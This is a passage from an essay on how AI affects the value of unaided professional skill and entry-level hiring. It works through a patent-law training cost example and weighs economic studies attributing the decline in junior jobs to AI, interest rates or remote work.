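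On a June 2026 panel quoted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor said he didn't think that human judgment and know-how would "have no economic value". He is more concerned about who will have the valuable kind. He told Lichtenberg that AI may eliminate some specialties while creating others, and that the people who lose the old careers generally can't take up the new roles. A worker who knows only how to get good results from one tool may be especially exposed, because the next tool could make that knowledge obsolete too.

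### When unaided skill keeps its value

Unaided skill keeps its value where mistakes are serious and slow to appear. A programmer can often run a test and find out within seconds whether AI-written code works, even if she couldn't have written it. But a patent lasts up to 20 years from its filing date, and a badly chosen word in one of its claims may do no visible harm until a competitor takes advantage of it. Until then, an expert's opinion is the main evidence of whether the claim is any good.

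Unaided judgment also keeps its value when a person knows something the AI system doesn't. A lawyer who has visited a client's factory may know that the client plans to replace steel parts with plastic next year. She could type this into the AI system, but first she has to realize that it affects the claims.

Some work is also still done without AI. Scientific American reports that in the Polish colonoscopy study, AI was available on some days and not on others. Patients seen on days without it depended on their doctors' unaided skill, which seemed to have declined. A hospital could solve this problem by making the tool available every day, which would help patients but leave the doctors more dependent on it. A lawyer questioning a witness or negotiating in person has less opportunity to consult AI, though this could change too.

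Unaided skill loses its value where AI is reliable, errors do little harm, or anyone can check the result. It loses value faster if AI becomes better than experts at finding its own mistakes, because a human reviewer then has little to add. Some skills that took years to learn have already lost value. London taxi drivers still have to memorize thousands of streets to get a license, but a driver with a satellite navigation app can now find most addresses without having learned any of them.

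These conditions apply to particular skills more than to whole professions, so a junior patent lawyer shouldn't treat all his seniors' skills as equally worth learning. Writing a standard description quickly without AI will probably be worth little in ten years. Knowing what a competitor could do with a claim is more likely to stay valuable, although it takes longer to learn and AI may eventually do that better too.

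## Entry-level hiring and who pays for learning on the job

A lawyer needs years of practice before she can judge what a competitor might do with a claim. Employers have usually paid much of the cost of those years and recovered part of it from the routine work that juniors did while they learned. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, an employer may stop hiring juniors even though it still needs experienced people.

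### The training bargain

Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, describes the traditional deal as routine work in return for mentoring and a path to expertise. Harker (2026), a Wharton School professor who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that the work was never the main point. In his example, a partner had to check a first-year associate's documents and often have them redone. Firms accepted this because it turned juniors into seniors, and the juniors' work helped offset the cost.

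The juniors' work, which Harker calls unproductive, must have been worth something, or automating it would change nothing. Suppose a patent firm trains a junior for three years. In the invented figures below, AI cuts the value of her routine work from $130,000 to $40,000, the price of getting the same work from software.

| Per year of training | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's routine work | $130,000 | $40,000 |
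| Value of her other work | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Her pay and overhead | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Senior lawyers' time spent teaching her | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net cost to the firm | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Once trained, she brings in $60,000 a year more than she costs and stays for another three years, so the firm gets back $180,000. Before AI, her training cost $90,000, so the firm gained $90,000 overall. With AI, her training costs $360,000, and the firm loses $180,000. She is as capable as she would have been before AI, and the firm has just as much use for a trained lawyer, but it would rather hire one that another firm has trained.

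The junior could preserve the bargain by accepting $60,000 a year less during her training. Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* why beginners often can't pay for their training this way. Most have little money, and they can't easily borrow against future earnings because a bank can't seize a lawyer's expertise if she fails to repay. They can offer only their labor in exchange for training, and AI has made that labor less valuable.

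The firm would also break even if she stayed for six years after her training instead of three, or if AI doubled what the firm earned from an experienced lawyer. The doubling is realistic if AI makes senior judgment more valuable. But a competitor can then offer her more money, and much of the benefit will go to her or to the competitor.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, describes a similar problem in government. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95 percent of what he did as a junior staffer at the council under President Clinton. He also says he wouldn't be the person he is today without that job.

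Furman doesn't think AI threatens junior people as such. He considers most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, safer than some senior economists at his old council, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions while those economists mostly write analysis and email it. By that reasoning, the bargain is weakest where juniors mainly produce documents, as they do in patent law.

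### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranks their occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

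News reports often quote an earlier figure of 16 percent, from the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in November 2025. Unlike the new estimate, that one adjusted for changes at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in about a year.

Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not let more of their existing young workers go, as the training bargain would predict. In the law-firm example, a junior with one year of training left would cost the firm another $120,000 and then earn it $180,000, so it should keep her and hire nobody new. The declines were largest in occupations where people tend to have AI do whole tasks for them, according to data on how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Where people used AI more as a helper, employment was flat or rising.

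However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress in *No Widespread Displacement* that these patterns are descriptive and can't establish how much AI caused. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and it shrinks the most when they account for education. In their main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller figure just includes zero.

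Adjusting for education makes the result hard to interpret. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so if something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates in particular, the adjustment helps remove that effect. But if AI is especially good at what people learn in college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's real effect.

The study also groups people by age rather than experience, so a 40-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer counts as an older worker. Since American lawyers rarely start before 25, the youngest group includes hardly any of them. Among people aged 26 to 30, the relative fall was only about 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The figures are therefore a better guide to the prospects of young programmers and customer-service agents than to those of young lawyers.

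### Interest rates, the pandemic and working from home

The most common objection is that the decline started too early for AI to have caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, analyzed 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Information, finance, and professional and technical services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations and less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed. Postings for junior and senior positions also fell roughly in parallel.

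Even if employers cut hiring at every level, the youngest group of workers may be the only one that shrinks. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group shrinks by 25 percent. The older groups stay the same size because each gains as many people from the group below as it loses to the one above.

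Both economists work for Google, which benefits if people don't blame AI for the lack of entry-level jobs. Zanna Iscenko is also one of Autor's co-authors on the patent trial, and she and Curto Millet thank Autor and Scott Strand, another co-author on the trial, for comments. But researchers without these ties have found similar timing. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that postings for more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. In Sweden, interest rates started rising seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and a study of job advertisements described in ProMarket found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline.

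Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reasonable replies. Their main estimate is 18 points after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and they point out that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Some employers hired too many people during the pandemic, but exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later decline wasn't just a correction.

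The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a single drop in hiring can keep reducing employment for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year, so that it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If hiring drops to 80 a year and stays there, the group shrinks to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and 320. This could explain why the gap in employment was still growing after the gap in postings had stabilized. Still, if interest rates had been the main cause, hiring should have started to recover when rates came down.

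The strongest challenge comes from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of remote work that used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by position and work history, so their measure is closer to experience than to age. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, each considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

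Remote work could reduce junior hiring by making beginners harder to supervise and teach. In the law-firm example, if remote work raised the cost of teaching from $50,000 a year to $80,000, the firm would only break even on a junior before AI automated any of her work. Automating even a little of it would then make training her a loss. Weak junior hiring may therefore result from remote work and AI together more than from either one alone.

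The two studies don't fully agree, however. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15. One study looks at young people's employment and the other at juniors' share of hiring, which might explain some of the disagreement. AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

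### How missing jobs and missing skills could reinforce each other

Autor's claim is about what people learn from working with AI, while the hiring data are about who gets hired. The two problems could make each other worse. If a junior who trains with AI becomes less able to make judgments without it, she is worth less to the firm afterward. In the law-firm example, if she later earned the firm $40,000 a year instead of $60,000, its loss on her would grow from $180,000 to $240,000. Firms would then have even less reason to hire beginners, and the people they turned away would get no practice.

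A shortage of experienced people should eventually encourage more training by raising their pay. Pay for experience already seems to be rising. Fortune (2026) quotes J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas as finding that "returns on job experience are increasing in AI-exposed occupations". But higher pay for experience mainly gives young people more reason to want training. A firm has more reason to provide it only if the workers it trains stay for less than they could earn elsewhere.

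In Ide's model, learning can suffer even if no entry-level jobs disappear. Beginners pick up hard-to-explain skills by working beside an expert, and end up as good as that expert. Suppose a brilliant patent lawyer has four juniors, and a mediocre one can't find any. AI lets the brilliant lawyer do the same work with two juniors, so the mediocre lawyer hires the other two. All four juniors still have jobs, and the two lawyers together produce more. But a generation later there are two brilliant lawyers and two mediocre ones, instead of four brilliant ones. Repeated across an economy, this can slow growth and eventually leave people worse off than if nobody had adopted AI.

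The result reverses if AI saves the brilliant lawyer enough time to take on much more work. If she can handle three times as many patents, and each original workload requires two juniors, she needs six, so more people learn from her than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but there is little data on where the affected juniors go. He cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

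Young people can also respond by starting in a different occupation. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, built a model in which they choose a first occupation partly for what it will teach them, and fitted it to LinkedIn résumé data. A financial analyst, for example, learns skills she can later use as a financial manager. If AI takes over much of the analyst's work, some people who would have become analysts choose other first jobs. In the model, these choices spread the effects of automation across occupations, so wages in the affected occupation fall less relative to others than they would if people didn't change their choices.

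That is good news for someone choosing a career, but it may create a problem for employers filling senior jobs. Gaur also finds that automating one occupation can lead to more automation further along the same career path. A likely reason is that fewer people gain the experience needed for the senior job, so employers have more reason to automate it too.

Unemployment data are consistent with this kind of adjustment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Someone who wanted to be a programmer but became a store manager would lower employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment.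 But unemployment figures can't show whether she learns as much in that job as she would have in programming.

### Why Autor doesn't expect another China shock

The danger Autor described to Lichtenberg is the loss of specialties, not a large net loss of jobs. If AI eliminated 100,000 translator jobs and created 100,000 robot technician jobs, total employment would be unchanged, but a 50-year-old translator would probably not become a technician.

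Some economists, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, have warned that AI could resemble the China shock that Autor made famous. Autor said on the podcast *Possible* that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". He argued that Chinese imports were purely harmful competition for American firms, whereas AI makes firms more productive. A furniture factory gained nothing when it lost its customers to a Chinese rival, but a law firm with a good AI tool can write more patents at a lower cost and may spend some of the savings on hiring.

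The distinction is sound for firms but less comforting for individual workers, because a graduate gains little from the productivity of a firm that doesn't hire her. "In any sense" also seems too strong, because Autor's worry about specialties resembles the China shock in an important way. In both cases, the country as a whole can gain while the people who lose their jobs fail to move into the new ones.

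His own research gives young people some reason for optimism. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026) summarizes a study in which Autor and colleagues found that new kinds of work in the postwar United States benefited college graduates under 30 more than anyone else. If AI follows that pattern, older workers will mostly lose work in old specialties while younger workers enter new ones. So far, the ADP data instead show older workers keeping their jobs and younger ones struggling to get hired. But employers can stop hiring within months, while a new occupation may take years to develop.

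### Who could pay instead

In the law-firm example, someone has to cover $60,000 for each year of a junior's training, or find a way to make it cheaper.

The best-tested way for firms to make training beginners cheaper is to teach them in person. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which in-person onboarding raised employees' later productivity and reduced the number who quit, even at a fully remote company. They also cite a study in which software engineers who sat near their teammates got 18.3 percent more feedback, and the youngest and newest benefited the most. None of this research was about AI, and it doesn't show that firms that teach in person hire more juniors. But better teaching should help whether remote work or AI is the main problem.

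Soundararajan suggests that employers redesign junior jobs and training so that AI supports learning. For example, a junior could review AI's drafts and explain each correction to a senior. She would be doing work the firm needs while practicing the judgment it will later pay for. There is much less evidence for such redesigns. Experiments on learning with AI have mostly lasted minutes or hours, and the juniors in the patent trial showed no average gain in reviewing.

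Universities could take over some of the teaching through legal clinics or realistic drafting exercises. Students would then pay for it through tuition, which is usually easier to borrow for than to borrow to supplement a trainee's reduced pay. But drafting exercises have no real client, and students spend less time beside an expert in a classroom than they would on the job.

Many employers are instead asking for AI skills. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required them in 2026, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. Learning to use AI may be quicker than learning the job itself, since the patent lawyers got almost all of the tool's benefit within the first two weeks, but universities will be tempted to concentrate on AI skills. Greathouse doubts that technical familiarity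 alone will sustain a career and proposes a "skills passport" to help people move between roles. The passport could help employers recognize unaided skill if someone tested holders without AI, but it wouldn't fund their training.

There is a reasonable economic case for governments to subsidize training. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais in which hiring inexperienced workers revealed how able they were. This helped the workers in the wider job market but did not benefit the firm that took the risk, so firms hire fewer beginners than would be best for society. The experiment supports a subsidy in principle but does not show how large it should be, and it predates ChatGPT.

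A subsidy could also be expensive, because employers would claim it for people they were going to hire anyway. If a subsidy of $60,000 a year per junior led a firm to hire 11 juniors instead of 10, taxpayers would pay $660,000 a year for one additional trainee. Paying only for hires above a firm's usual number would reduce the waste, although a firm could then get more money by cutting its hiring first and restoring it later.

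The right policy also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic because managers can learn to supervise remote beginners better, and they think more dramatic measures would be needed if AI were the main cause. If high interest rates were the cause, lower rates should bring back many of the jobs without any training program.

Governments can act more directly as employers. Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did with 35, but he considers whether AI should replace the rest a separate and more important question. Many of the council's junior staff go on to doctoral programs, and Furman himself later returned to run it. A law firm loses its investment when a trained junior leaves for a competitor, but a government can still benefit when former staff apply their training elsewhere in the country.
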